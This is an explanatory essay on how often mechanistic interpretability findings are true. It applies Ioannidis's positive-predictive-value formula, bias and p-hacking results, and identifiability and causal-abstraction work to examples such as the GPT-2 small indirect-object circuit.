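# The positive predictive value of mechanistic interpretability claims

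## What mechanistic interpretability claims, and what would make a claim true

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Training a language model adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes out the procedure the model follows, so researchers can look up every weight and still not know how the model does any particular thing. A finding in this field explains a behaviour by identifying the parts that produce it and what those parts do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking a network into components, describing what each component does, and checking the descriptions.

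The positive predictive value of such findings is the share of them that are true. Doctors use the same term for the share of positive test results that come from people who have the disease. Whether someone has a disease is fairly definite, but interpretability papers use similar words for quite different claims, some of which are much easier to establish than others.

### The parts of a language model and the tools for studying them

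Much of the field's basic work concerns GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, tiny by current standards. Like other transformers, it splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream. Each of the model's twelve layers in turn reads from this stream and adds its output to it.

Each layer contains twelve attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head spreads its weight over that token and the earlier ones (researchers say that it "attends" to them) and copies over a transformed version of the information there. The MLP works on one token at a time, passing that token's numbers through simple units called neurons. The values that all these parts take on a given input are called activations. After the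 last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

Two common tools read a model's activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is about the past. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that features will be more specific. One widely used SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features for the 768 numbers in the residual stream.

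The other tools interfere with the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The crude way is to set the component's output to zero, but later parts of the network may depend on its usual value, so many researchers substitute an average over similar inputs. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to see whether the output shifts, for instance towards refusing requests.

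### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference:

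$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of 3.56 means that Mary is about 35 times as probable as John, because the ratio of the two probabilities is $e$ raised to the logit difference. The model gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

Their explanation is a three-step algorithm: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They traced the responsible heads backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes one head's influence on one chosen later part of the model while holding the other heads fixed. This gave a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first and signal the repetition. S-Inhibition Heads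 carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John", so they copy "Mary" to the output. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads provide a second way of detecting the repetition. Surprisingly, Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely. Backup Name Mover Heads mostly matter when the main ones are missing. The circuit uses each head only at particular tokens, so it includes 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

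To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to about 87% of the full model's. This comparison measures the circuit's faithfulness. The test left all the MLPs running, and the model cannot do the task if every MLP after the first is removed, so the 26 heads explain only the attention half of the computation.

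The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls this the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and uses the published heads as an answer key for other methods. Because of that standing, and because the original paper reports its own failures openly, the task is a good example for showing what different claims require.

### Five kinds of claim

Stated for Mary and John, in rising order of strength, the claims that interpretability papers make would run as follows:

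1. A property can be read from the activations: a probe on the end of the sentence can tell that "John" has occurred twice.
2. A part affects the behaviour: head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) changes how strongly the model prefers "Mary".
3. A part plays a named role: head 9.9 copies whichever name it attends to.
4. A set of parts carries out a stated algorithm: 26 heads find the repeated name, suppress it and output the other.
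5. The same account holds on new inputs and in other models.

Papers often shift from one kind of claim to another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This judgement is somewhat subjective, because it depends on whether the reader takes a verb like "encodes" to imply a cause.

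**From readable to causal.** Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran 300 prompts of the Mary-and-John type through GPT-2 small and searched for SAE features that separated failures from successes. (They required the model to write the right name outright, which is why they report 80% accuracy where Wang and colleagues report 99.3%.) One feature, labelled in a catalogue as relating to cryptographic keys, was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. It responds to the words "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone hands over the keys. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the feature at the layer where they found it, the model got two of the 45 right, down from three. The feature predicted failure very well, but removing it gave no support to the idea that an association with encryption was causing the failures.

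**From an effect to a role.** Path patching established that head 9.9 matters to the output, but not what it does there, so Wang and colleagues ran further experiments to find out. The Name Mover Heads put on average 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. This is decent evidence that these heads copy the name they attend to. The evidence for the Duplicate Token Heads is thinner, and the researchers list checks on them that they skipped for lack of time. Induction Heads are named for continuing a sequence that has occurred before. In this circuit their output works as a pointer to the position of the first "John", so a researcher who inferred their role from their name would have been wrong.

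Tests of effect, used alone, can also make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer, because the backup heads took over.

A study of a different model shows how much more evidence a claim about a component's role requires. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found heads in the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen whose removal damaged arithmetic with clock times. Classifiers could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's activation repaired 82% of the damage. To test whether this head determines which operation the model performs, Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose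 by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a prompt with the same operation as the target, which should have had no such effect. The patch had carried over general context and nothing specific to addition. This result does not refute the claim that the head determines the operation, since a head could do so in its own prompt and still be unable to override the operation in another. But it removes most of the reason for believing the claim.

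Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and a researcher can insert the information where it is false and predictably make the model err. Successful steering is partial evidence that activations meet these conditions. But Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction that controls the output may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

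If a model contains two separate circuits that can each do the same task, a researcher who finds only one will measure excellent faithfulness but have half the explanation. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the scores. If the circuit is complete, the scores should be similar. They were similar for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). Moreover, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the 26-head circuit.

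Wang and colleagues measured what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, which means that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter. It requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the model's activations, layer by layer. This is the best available statement of what would make an algorithmic claim true, but it doesn't specify how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this depends on what the explanation is for. For example, the claim "These 26 heads perform the task" may be true at a tolerance of 15% but false at 5%.

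An explanation found in one setting can be tested in others. If the model works by spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary's good day between the two clauses, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John, as a control, gave 0.4%. This counts in the explanation's favour, because it predicted a failure it was not built to account for. But the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the published analysis does not explain. On prompts with similar repetitions, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the circuit alone outperforms the full model, so the model must be doing something else as well.

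Before testing whether a claim holds in other models, we need to decide what would count as "the same circuit". The number 9.9 doesn't identify a matching head in a different network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways mechanisms could correspond: what they do, where they sit, when they appear in training, how they connect to other parts, and what region of weight space they occupy. The paper tracks heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of the Pythia model family, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random seed. These heads appeared after about a thousand training steps in almost every run, but their positions varied a good deal more. A claim that other models have the same head would therefore be right about timing but less reliable about location.

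### What it means for a claim to survive

Nobody knows the true explanation for most networks, so researchers have to judge claims by whether they survive stricter tests. The names for these tests are used inconsistently. The Turing Way, a community handbook on research practice, notes that the Association for Computing Machinery adopted definitions that swap "reproducible" and "replicable". In the more common usage, reproduction means rerunning the original analysis on the original data, and replication means testing the claim with new code, data or models. A result is robust if it holds when someone analyses the same data in a different but equally defensible way. Generalisation is the widest test, and it requires the claim to hold across inputs and models beyond those that the original work examined.

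The distinctions matter because a result can pass one test and fail another. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises a large programme that measured this in the social sciences. Teams reran the analyses of 143 papers, and 74% reproduced at least approximately. In a separate sample of 164, 49% replicated with new data. Across the programme, the measures of credibility were only weakly related, so success on one was a poor guide to success on another.

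An interpretability result may reproduce when the same code is rerun but change with new prompts or different analytic choices. Moghadasi and Ghaderi published their code and prompts, and anyone who reruns them should find that the cryptographic-keys feature ranks first. When they generated new prompts from five random seeds, it ranked first for only one of them. The behaviour itself was much more stable, with the model failing on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts under every seed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analytic choices for one model on one task. One of the two most common conclusions placed the model's behaviour in early layers and the other placed it in late layers, though each analysis might reproduce perfectly.

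The evidence for the Mary-and-John circuit is also mixed. An automated search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) partially replicated it by another method, finding nine heads, all among the original 26. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found the same basic algorithm in the larger GPT-2 medium, except that the negative head there attends only to the second "John" and directly lowers that name's score.

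## The formula for the share of positive findings that are true

Several groups have examined the Mary-and-John circuit, but most published claims never get that much attention. We can still estimate the share of a field's positive findings that are true from how often the ideas it tests are true and how often its tests give wrong results. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, did this for medicine and concluded that most of its positive findings are probably false. The same calculation applies to any field that tests ideas and reports the ones that pass.

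### Deriving the formula

Suppose researchers test 1,100 explanations, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false. The prior odds, $R$, are the ratio of true to false explanations before testing, so $R = 0.1$. Suppose the test passes 80% of the true explanations and 5% of the false ones. Its power, $1-\beta$, is then 80%, where $\beta$ is the share of true explanations it misses, and its false-positive rate, $\alpha$, is 5%.

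| | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | $(1-\beta)R$: 80 | $\alpha$: 50 |
| Fail the test | $\beta R$: 20 | $1-\alpha$: 950 |

(The symbols give the size of each cell relative to the number of false explanations tested.) The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the true share of the top row:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{R - \beta R + \alpha} = \frac{0.08}{0.13} \approx 0.62$$

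So 38% of the positive findings are false, although the test passes only 5% of false explanations. The share is this high because there were ten times as many false explanations as true ones to begin with.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, points out that the same result looks simpler in odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = R \times \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds that a finding is true. Here it is 0.8/0.05 = 16, so odds of 0.1 become odds of 1.6, or a probability of 0.62. With this test, a positive finding is more likely false than true whenever $R$ is below 1/16. If researchers search 30,000 genes for the 30 that matter, $R$ is about 0.001, and the same test gives a PPV below 2%.

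### Bias and competing teams

So far every error has been bad luck. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, $u$, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, because of how they designed, ran or selected the work. The model applies $u$ equally to true and false explanations. With $u = 0.3$, 6 of the 20 true explanations that failed the test move to the top row of the table, as do 285 of the 950 false ones:

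$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R + u\beta R}{R + \alpha - \beta R + u - u\alpha + u\beta R} = \frac{0.086}{0.421} \approx 0.20$$

With these inputs, bias raises the effective false-positive rate from 5% to 33.5% and cuts the likelihood ratio from 16 to about 2.6. Ioannidis assigns these inputs to a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology.

A third version covers several teams that independently test the same question. A true explanation fails all $n$ tests with probability $\beta^n$, and a false one fails them all with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. Among explanations that at least one team reports as a success, the true share, leaving bias aside, is

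$$\text{PPV} = \frac{R(1-\beta^n)}{R + 1 - (1-\alpha)^n - R\beta^n}$$

If ten teams test each explanation, at least one team gets a positive result for nearly all of the 100 true explanations and about 401 of the 1,000 false ones, so the PPV is again about 0.20. Ioannidis concluded that findings in "hotter" fields are less likely to be true.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, call this conclusion a fallacy. The formula gives the probability that a claim is true when all we know is that at least one of $n$ studies supported it. The PPV of a single positive study does not depend on how many other people are working on the question. In the example, the ten teams would produce about 800 correct positive reports and 500 incorrect ones, so 62% of the positive reports are still correct. Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings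 Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, responds that the equation is correct as labelled, and that competing teams may publicise only their successes.

One side is counting reports and the other is counting distinct claims. The lower figure is the right one for a reader who hears about one team's success and never learns of nine failures. If all the results are public, having more teams helps. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make this point about replication in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. In the example, if explanations have to pass two independent tests, 64 true ones and two or three false ones get through, for a PPV of 0.96. With a bias of 0.3 in each test, the PPV is only about 0.40, and it would be lower still if the second team repeated the first team's mistakes.

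### How ordinary choices produce false positives

Researchers can reach a bias of 0.3 without committing fraud or doing anything else their colleagues would object to. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments in which there was no effect to find. By the usual standard, a result is significant when its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there is no effect, is below 0.05. A researcher who chooses one analysis in advance will therefore get a false positive 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues gave their simulated researcher four kinds of flexibility and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant, using 15,000 simulated samples for each scenario.

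| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and test either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 give no result | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
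| All four | 60.7% |

In Ioannidis's terms, the false-positive rate with bias is $\alpha + u(1-\alpha)$. The first three liberties correspond to a $u$ of about 0.27, close to the 0.3 in the example. All four correspond to about 0.59, which would lower the PPV to 0.13. These figures are for a researcher who uses every liberty whenever it helps, and the simulations do not measure how many people do that. But at least one of the liberties is common. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

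They also ran an experiment and reported that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth (p = 0.040). They described the experiment truthfully but left out a third group who had heard a different song, many other questions the students had answered, and their own checks for significance after roughly every ten participants. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

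It would be natural to conclude that a researcher who runs only one analysis is safe. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why this is wrong. They distinguish four procedures:

1. The researcher has only one possible test and runs it.
2. The researcher could run many tests but fixes the choice before seeing the data.
3. The researcher runs one test, but would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different.
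4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Most people think the problem is running many tests and reporting the best result. Gelman and Loken believe that researchers usually run a single test but choose it after seeing the data, which also raises the false-positive rate. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when the questions are about health care or about the military. The pattern might appear only among men, which the researcher could explain by saying that men are more ideological, or only among women, who could be more sensitive to context. Each analysis would be reasonable given the data that suggested it.

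Suppose that there is no real pattern in either sex and that the researcher tests only the sex in which the pattern looks stronger. Although the researcher runs only one test, it gives a false positive 9.75% of the time ($1 - 0.95^2$), because a fluke in either sex would have led to a positive finding. The false positive rate is guaranteed to be 5% only if the choice of test doesn't depend on the data. In a 2018 blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, Gelman adds that decisions about how to clean and code the data create forking paths in the same way.

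### Is the bias term fair?

Goodman and Greenland agree that false findings are more common than many readers suspect, and they endorse most of Ioannidis's practical advice. But they deny that the calculation proves anything about the medical literature, for two main reasons.

Goodman and Greenland's first complaint is that $u$ lumps together practices that do very different amounts of damage. Suppose a trial of a heart drug finds no clear effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a strong effect on heart function (p = 0.001). The researchers might report both results and emphasise the second, leave out the deaths, or manipulate the data until the drug appears to save lives. The model treats all three as a negative result turned positive, but in the first two cases the claim about heart function could be correct. Goodman and Greenland also think the model sometimes penalises exploratory research twice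 for testing many unlikely ideas, once through low prior odds and again through a high $u$.

The second complaint is that the formula treats a result as either significant or not. A p-value of 0.0001 counts for no more than one of 0.04, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the likelihood ratio can never exceed 20. Goodman and Greenland calculate that in a study with 80% power, the likelihood ratio is 99 for a p-value of exactly 0.001 and only 2.7 for one of exactly 0.05. Starting from $R = 0.1$, the probability that the finding is true would be 0.91 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. The 0.62 in the example is an average over strong and weak results.

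Ioannidis replies that the equations accept any value of $\alpha$, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so the weak results are not a rare exception. The reply also contains a useful limit. As the test's own errors shrink to nothing, the PPV approaches

$$\text{PPV}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{u}{R+u}$$

With $R = 0.1$ and $u = 0.3$, this is 0.25. A perfect test would raise the PPV only from 0.20 to 0.25, while removing the bias and keeping the imperfect test would raise it to 0.62. Findings can be more likely true than false only if $u$ is smaller than $R$.

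Goodman and Greenland seem right that this isn't a proof, since the conclusion depends heavily on values of $u$ that Ioannidis chose rather than measured. Their point about the heart drug also matters for estimating $u$, because researchers can change their question halfway through a paper and still answer the new one well. But both objections are about the formula's inputs, and the formula still gives the right answer when the inputs are right.

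### Estimates from published p-values

Jager and Leek (2013), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, tried to measure the share of false findings directly. They collected 5,322 p-values from abstracts published in five leading journals between 2000 and 2010. If there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so false positives should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Real effects produce p-values that cluster near zero. They fitted a mixture of the two patterns to the data and estimated that 14% of the significant results were false.

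Andrew Gelman objected that this assumes a literature without p-hacking, which was the point in dispute. Jager and Leek acknowledge that p-hacking breaks their assumption and could bias the estimate. For example, if researchers each run 20 tests where there is no real effect and report only the smallest p-value, 28% of the significant p-values they report will fall below 0.01, compared with 20% if they were evenly spread. Some of these false findings will therefore look like real effects.

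Other critics said that the sample mixed different kinds of study and counted several related p-values from the same abstract. In *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, Schimmack and Bartoš (2023) repeated the exercise with only clinical trials and one p-value per abstract. They estimated the maximum false share rather than the share itself. This maximum depends on the share of all tests that come out significant. If 30 of 100 tests are significant, at most about 12% of those 30 can be false. Journals publish few negative results, so they used the distribution of the positive results to infer how many negative ones were missing. They estimated the maximum at 13%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 21%. Jager and Leek's method gave 19% on the same data.

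These results contradict Ioannidis's title more than they contradict the formula. For a well-run trial with even prior odds and a $u$ of 0.1, Ioannidis calculates a PPV of 85%, which means 15% of positive findings are false. Large trials in top journals tend to test treatments that already have some evidence in their favor, so a low rate of false findings there is about what we should expect.

The conflict is sharper for the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, which publishes many observational studies. The preprint of Jager and Leek's *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true* (2013) puts the share of the journal's positive findings that are false at 11%, whereas Ioannidis expects most exploratory findings in epidemiology to be false. But the method detects only false findings that look like chance. If coffee drinkers are more likely to smoke, a large study could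 link coffee to lung cancer with a tiny p-value, and Jager and Leek's model would count this as a true discovery. Their estimate is therefore much better evidence about how many findings are flukes than about how many are real associations with the wrong explanation.

### What the terms mean for interpretability

Few interpretability papers report p-values, so nobody can apply Jager and Leek's method to this literature. The formula still works, because it needs only a test that some explanations pass and others fail. A researcher might accept a circuit if it reproduces at least 85% of the model's logit difference, or accept a description of a feature if it predicts when the feature will be active. Then $\alpha$ is the chance that a false explanation passes the test, and power is the chance that a true one does. Posterior odds still equal prior odds times power over $\alpha$.

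In mechanistic interpretability, nobody sets $\alpha$ in advance. In a clinical trial, researchers choose an $\alpha$ of 5%, and statistical theory guarantees that rate if its assumptions hold. A threshold of 85% faithfulness might correspond to an $\alpha$ of 1% or of 60%, and the only way to find out is to try the test on explanations already known to be false. With $R = 0.1$ and power of 0.8, an $\alpha$ of 30% gives a PPV of only 0.21, even without bias. A PPV of 0.9 would require an $\alpha$ below 0.9%.

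More data will not necessarily help. A larger trial protects against flukes, but interpretability researchers can usually generate as many prompts as they like, so flukes are often the smaller worry. Their problem is closer to that of the coffee study, because a wrong explanation that predicts the right outputs will keep passing the test however many prompts they add. For example, the 26-head Mary-and-John circuit and its smaller version both pass the faithfulness test, though they can't both be the complete list of heads involved.

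A test also has no single false-positive rate, because some false explanations are much more likely to pass than others. Twenty-six heads picked at random would probably fail a faithfulness test. But suppose a program searches through thousands of candidate circuits for the one with the highest faithfulness, and the researcher then cites its faithfulness on the same prompts as evidence. Almost anything the program returns will pass, whether or not it is true, so $\alpha$ is close to 1 and we learn very little from the test. We need to know $\alpha$ for the kind of false explanation that the method tends to produce.

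Papers often run several tests. Their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if a false explanation that passes one test is no more likely than other false explanations to pass the next. Three tests with a ratio of 3 each would then give a combined ratio of 27. In Quirke's study of clock arithmetic, a head that merely carried general context could have passed the removal, decoding and restoration tests for that one reason. In that case, the three tests together would have provided little more evidence than one of them.

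The formula's bias term applies to interpretability almost unchanged, because researchers choose prompts, metrics, ablation methods and thresholds, often after seeing some results. Ioannidis (2005) mentions "artificial intelligence methods" as an example of analytical methods that are still experimental, where researchers may report only the best results.

### Explanations that are partly true

The formula sorts explanations into true and false, but many don't fit either category. In *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017), Gelman makes a similar criticism of the original argument, noting that statistical claims are only loosely tied to the scientific hypotheses they are meant to support.

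One response is to treat truth as a matter of degree and set a threshold for counting a finding as true. In *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022) simulated literatures of 5,000 positive findings in which effects could have any size. They counted a finding as true if the real effect was above a minimum and in the reported direction. For the scenario in the example, with $u = 0.3$, the PPV was between 17% and 20% for every distribution of effects they tried, so the simple formula is a good approximation. It is less accurate for the good clinical trial, where the PPV fell from 85% to as low as 76%, because powerful tests also detect real effects that are just too small to count. An interpretability test that is good at detecting true circuits may likewise pass many that are nearly right, and whether these are successes or false positives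 depends on how close to right a circuit must be to count as true.

Neves and colleagues could separate true findings from false ones by effect size alone, but an explanation of a network can be wrong in several ways at once. A paper might identify the right heads but misdescribe what one of them does, or get the first two steps of an algorithm right and the third wrong. We could judge each claim separately, but the PPV would then depend on whether we count individual claims or whole explanations. The Mary-and-John circuit, for example, has seven groups of heads, each with its own stated role. If each role had a 90% chance of being correct, and the errors were independent, the chance that all seven were correct would be 48%. The same body of work could therefore have a PPV of 0.9 if we count roles and less than 0.5 if we count circuits.

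## How likely an explanation is before it is tested

The prior odds, $R$, depend heavily on how specific an explanation is. If Wang and colleagues are right about the Mary-and-John circuit, 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matter to the task, so the claim that a randomly chosen head matters has prior odds of 26 to 118, or 0.22. The claim that the circuit consists of exactly those 26 heads has far lower prior odds, because there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ possible sets of 26.

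### How many circuits there are

Automated searches often look for individual connections between parts, called edges, instead of whole heads. In the version of GPT-2 small's graph in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), there are 32,491 edges, of which 28,512 run from one attention head to another. The number of possible circuits with 200 edges is

$$\binom{32491}{200} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{527}$$

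The number of possible circuits depends on how researchers draw the graph. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every part of the model a separate copy at each token. For Mary-and-John prompts, this produces about 590,000 edges and roughly $10^{779}$ possible circuits of the same size.

Many of these circuits are nearly the same. For any given 200-edge circuit in the smaller graph, about $10^{99}$ others share at least 180 of its edges. Even if every circuit that close to the right one counts as correct, a circuit picked at random has only one chance in $10^{428}$ of being correct. In practice, a search program picks the circuit by measuring the effects of thousands of edges, which rules out nearly all of the candidates. But the space is so large that many wrong circuits could remain. Across the whole space, a faithfulness test that passed only one wrong circuit in $10^{100}$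 would still pass about $10^{427}$ wrong circuits.

Explaining a circuit also requires saying what each of its parts does. The Mary-and-John circuit has seven groups of heads. If each group could plausibly have any of ten roles, there would be ten million possible explanations of that circuit.

Suppose $K$ mutually incompatible explanations all pass a test perfectly. A researcher with no other reason to prefer one has at most a $1/K$ chance of being right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence could single out one value for it, and the same idea applies to explanations.

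### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria single out one explanation. They trained very small networks so that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

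"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" tried both of the usual ways of finding an explanation on a network trained to compute XOR. One is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. When every possible sub-network was run on its own, 85 got every answer right. Each of these circuits had, on average, 535.8 readings of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent from one layer to the next, or about 45,500 in total. The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Tests of two XOR algorithms found 159 ways, including some for each algorithm, of matching the algorithm's steps to neurons such that swapping activations between inputs always had the effect the algorithm implied.

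There are so many readings partly because a neuron's activation can take any value, while a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff. In a second XOR network, a cutoff of −0.003 makes one neuron a NAND gate, which is off only when both inputs are on. A cutoff of 0.321 makes the same neuron a NOR gate, which is on only when both inputs are off.

The PPV can also be calculated for this second network. There are 56 logical formulas for XOR within the depth limit that Méloux and colleagues set, and four of them matched the network perfectly. Suppose the network really computes exactly one of the 56 and all were equally likely beforehand. Then $R$ is 1/55, the power is 1, and the false-positive rate is 3/55, or about 5.5%. The PPV is only 0.25, even though this is a good test by the standards of medicine.

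The four formulas can fairly be counted as two rival explanations, however. One is "at least one input is on, and not both", and another is "it is not the case that both or neither are on". These two match the same neurons with the labels reversed, and the remaining two formulas are related in the same way.

The number of explanations increased with the size of the network. The circuit-first method found a median of 38 explanations in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 in networks with five. For the algorithm-first method, the median rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished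 handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

These results prove that the criteria can't guarantee a unique explanation. They are much weaker evidence of how many explanations a language model would have. An XOR network has only four possible inputs to test, apart from noise, whereas a language model has a practically unlimited supply, which could rule out more explanations. But a language model also has vastly more parts, which could allow more explanations in the first place.

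### Why a flexible enough map fits any algorithm

The algorithm-first method rests on the theory of causal abstraction, which says that a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. For example, an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task might have one variable for whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The network may spread this information over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map that rewrites the activations in new coordinates without losing any information. They then swap a few of these coordinates between two prompts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm implies.

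Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any reversible map, any algorithm for a task will fit any network that solves it. The proof makes four other assumptions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs, as it is for text.
- Each layer must keep all the information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer must have some activations that would produce it.
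- The network must have enough layers and neurons to carry out the algorithm's steps in order.

These assumptions are mostly reasonable for language models, although Sutter and colleagues note exceptions. The result follows because the activations identify the whole prompt, so the map can compute the algorithm's variable by itself. After the swap, the map can also produce whatever activations make the network give the required answer, which means that all of the interesting computation happens in the map.

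Sutter and colleagues found that the maps could work even when the network couldn't solve the task. They used small neural networks as maps and tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. They reached 100% accuracy on a version of the Mary-and-John task in models whose weights were still random. They could also align the algorithm, less perfectly, to the two smallest models after training, which never learn the task. Passing a test is no reason to believe an explanation if the explanation also passes for a network that has learned nothing.

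Philosophers faced a similar problem much earlier. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe early theories that said a physical system runs a computation if some mapping connects the system's states to the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this was too permissive, because almost anything can count as running almost any program if the mapping can be chosen freely.

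Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which here means rotations of the activations, and this makes it possible for the test to fail. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex non-linear map was nearly perfectly accurate throughout training, even at the very start, but the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. Restricting the maps in this way is only justified if networks store the relevant information along straight directions, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the features in question are stored this way, and admit that they can't formally justify the intuition that linear maps give more believable results.

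Another restriction is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. The non-linear map failed when the test prompts used names absent from its training prompts. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the right setting for deciding which maps to allow. This requirement seems better because it doesn't depend on a guess about how networks store information.

Linear maps can also make a model appear to have mechanisms it doesn't have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female and affects nothing else. A researcher could choose a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether verbs are plural. Swapping the activations along it from a sentence about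 a woman into one about a man would change "is" to "are", as if the model used plural verbs for women, although only the researcher's map connects gender to the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found similar false features in real models, for verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Too little evidence, or too many mechanisms

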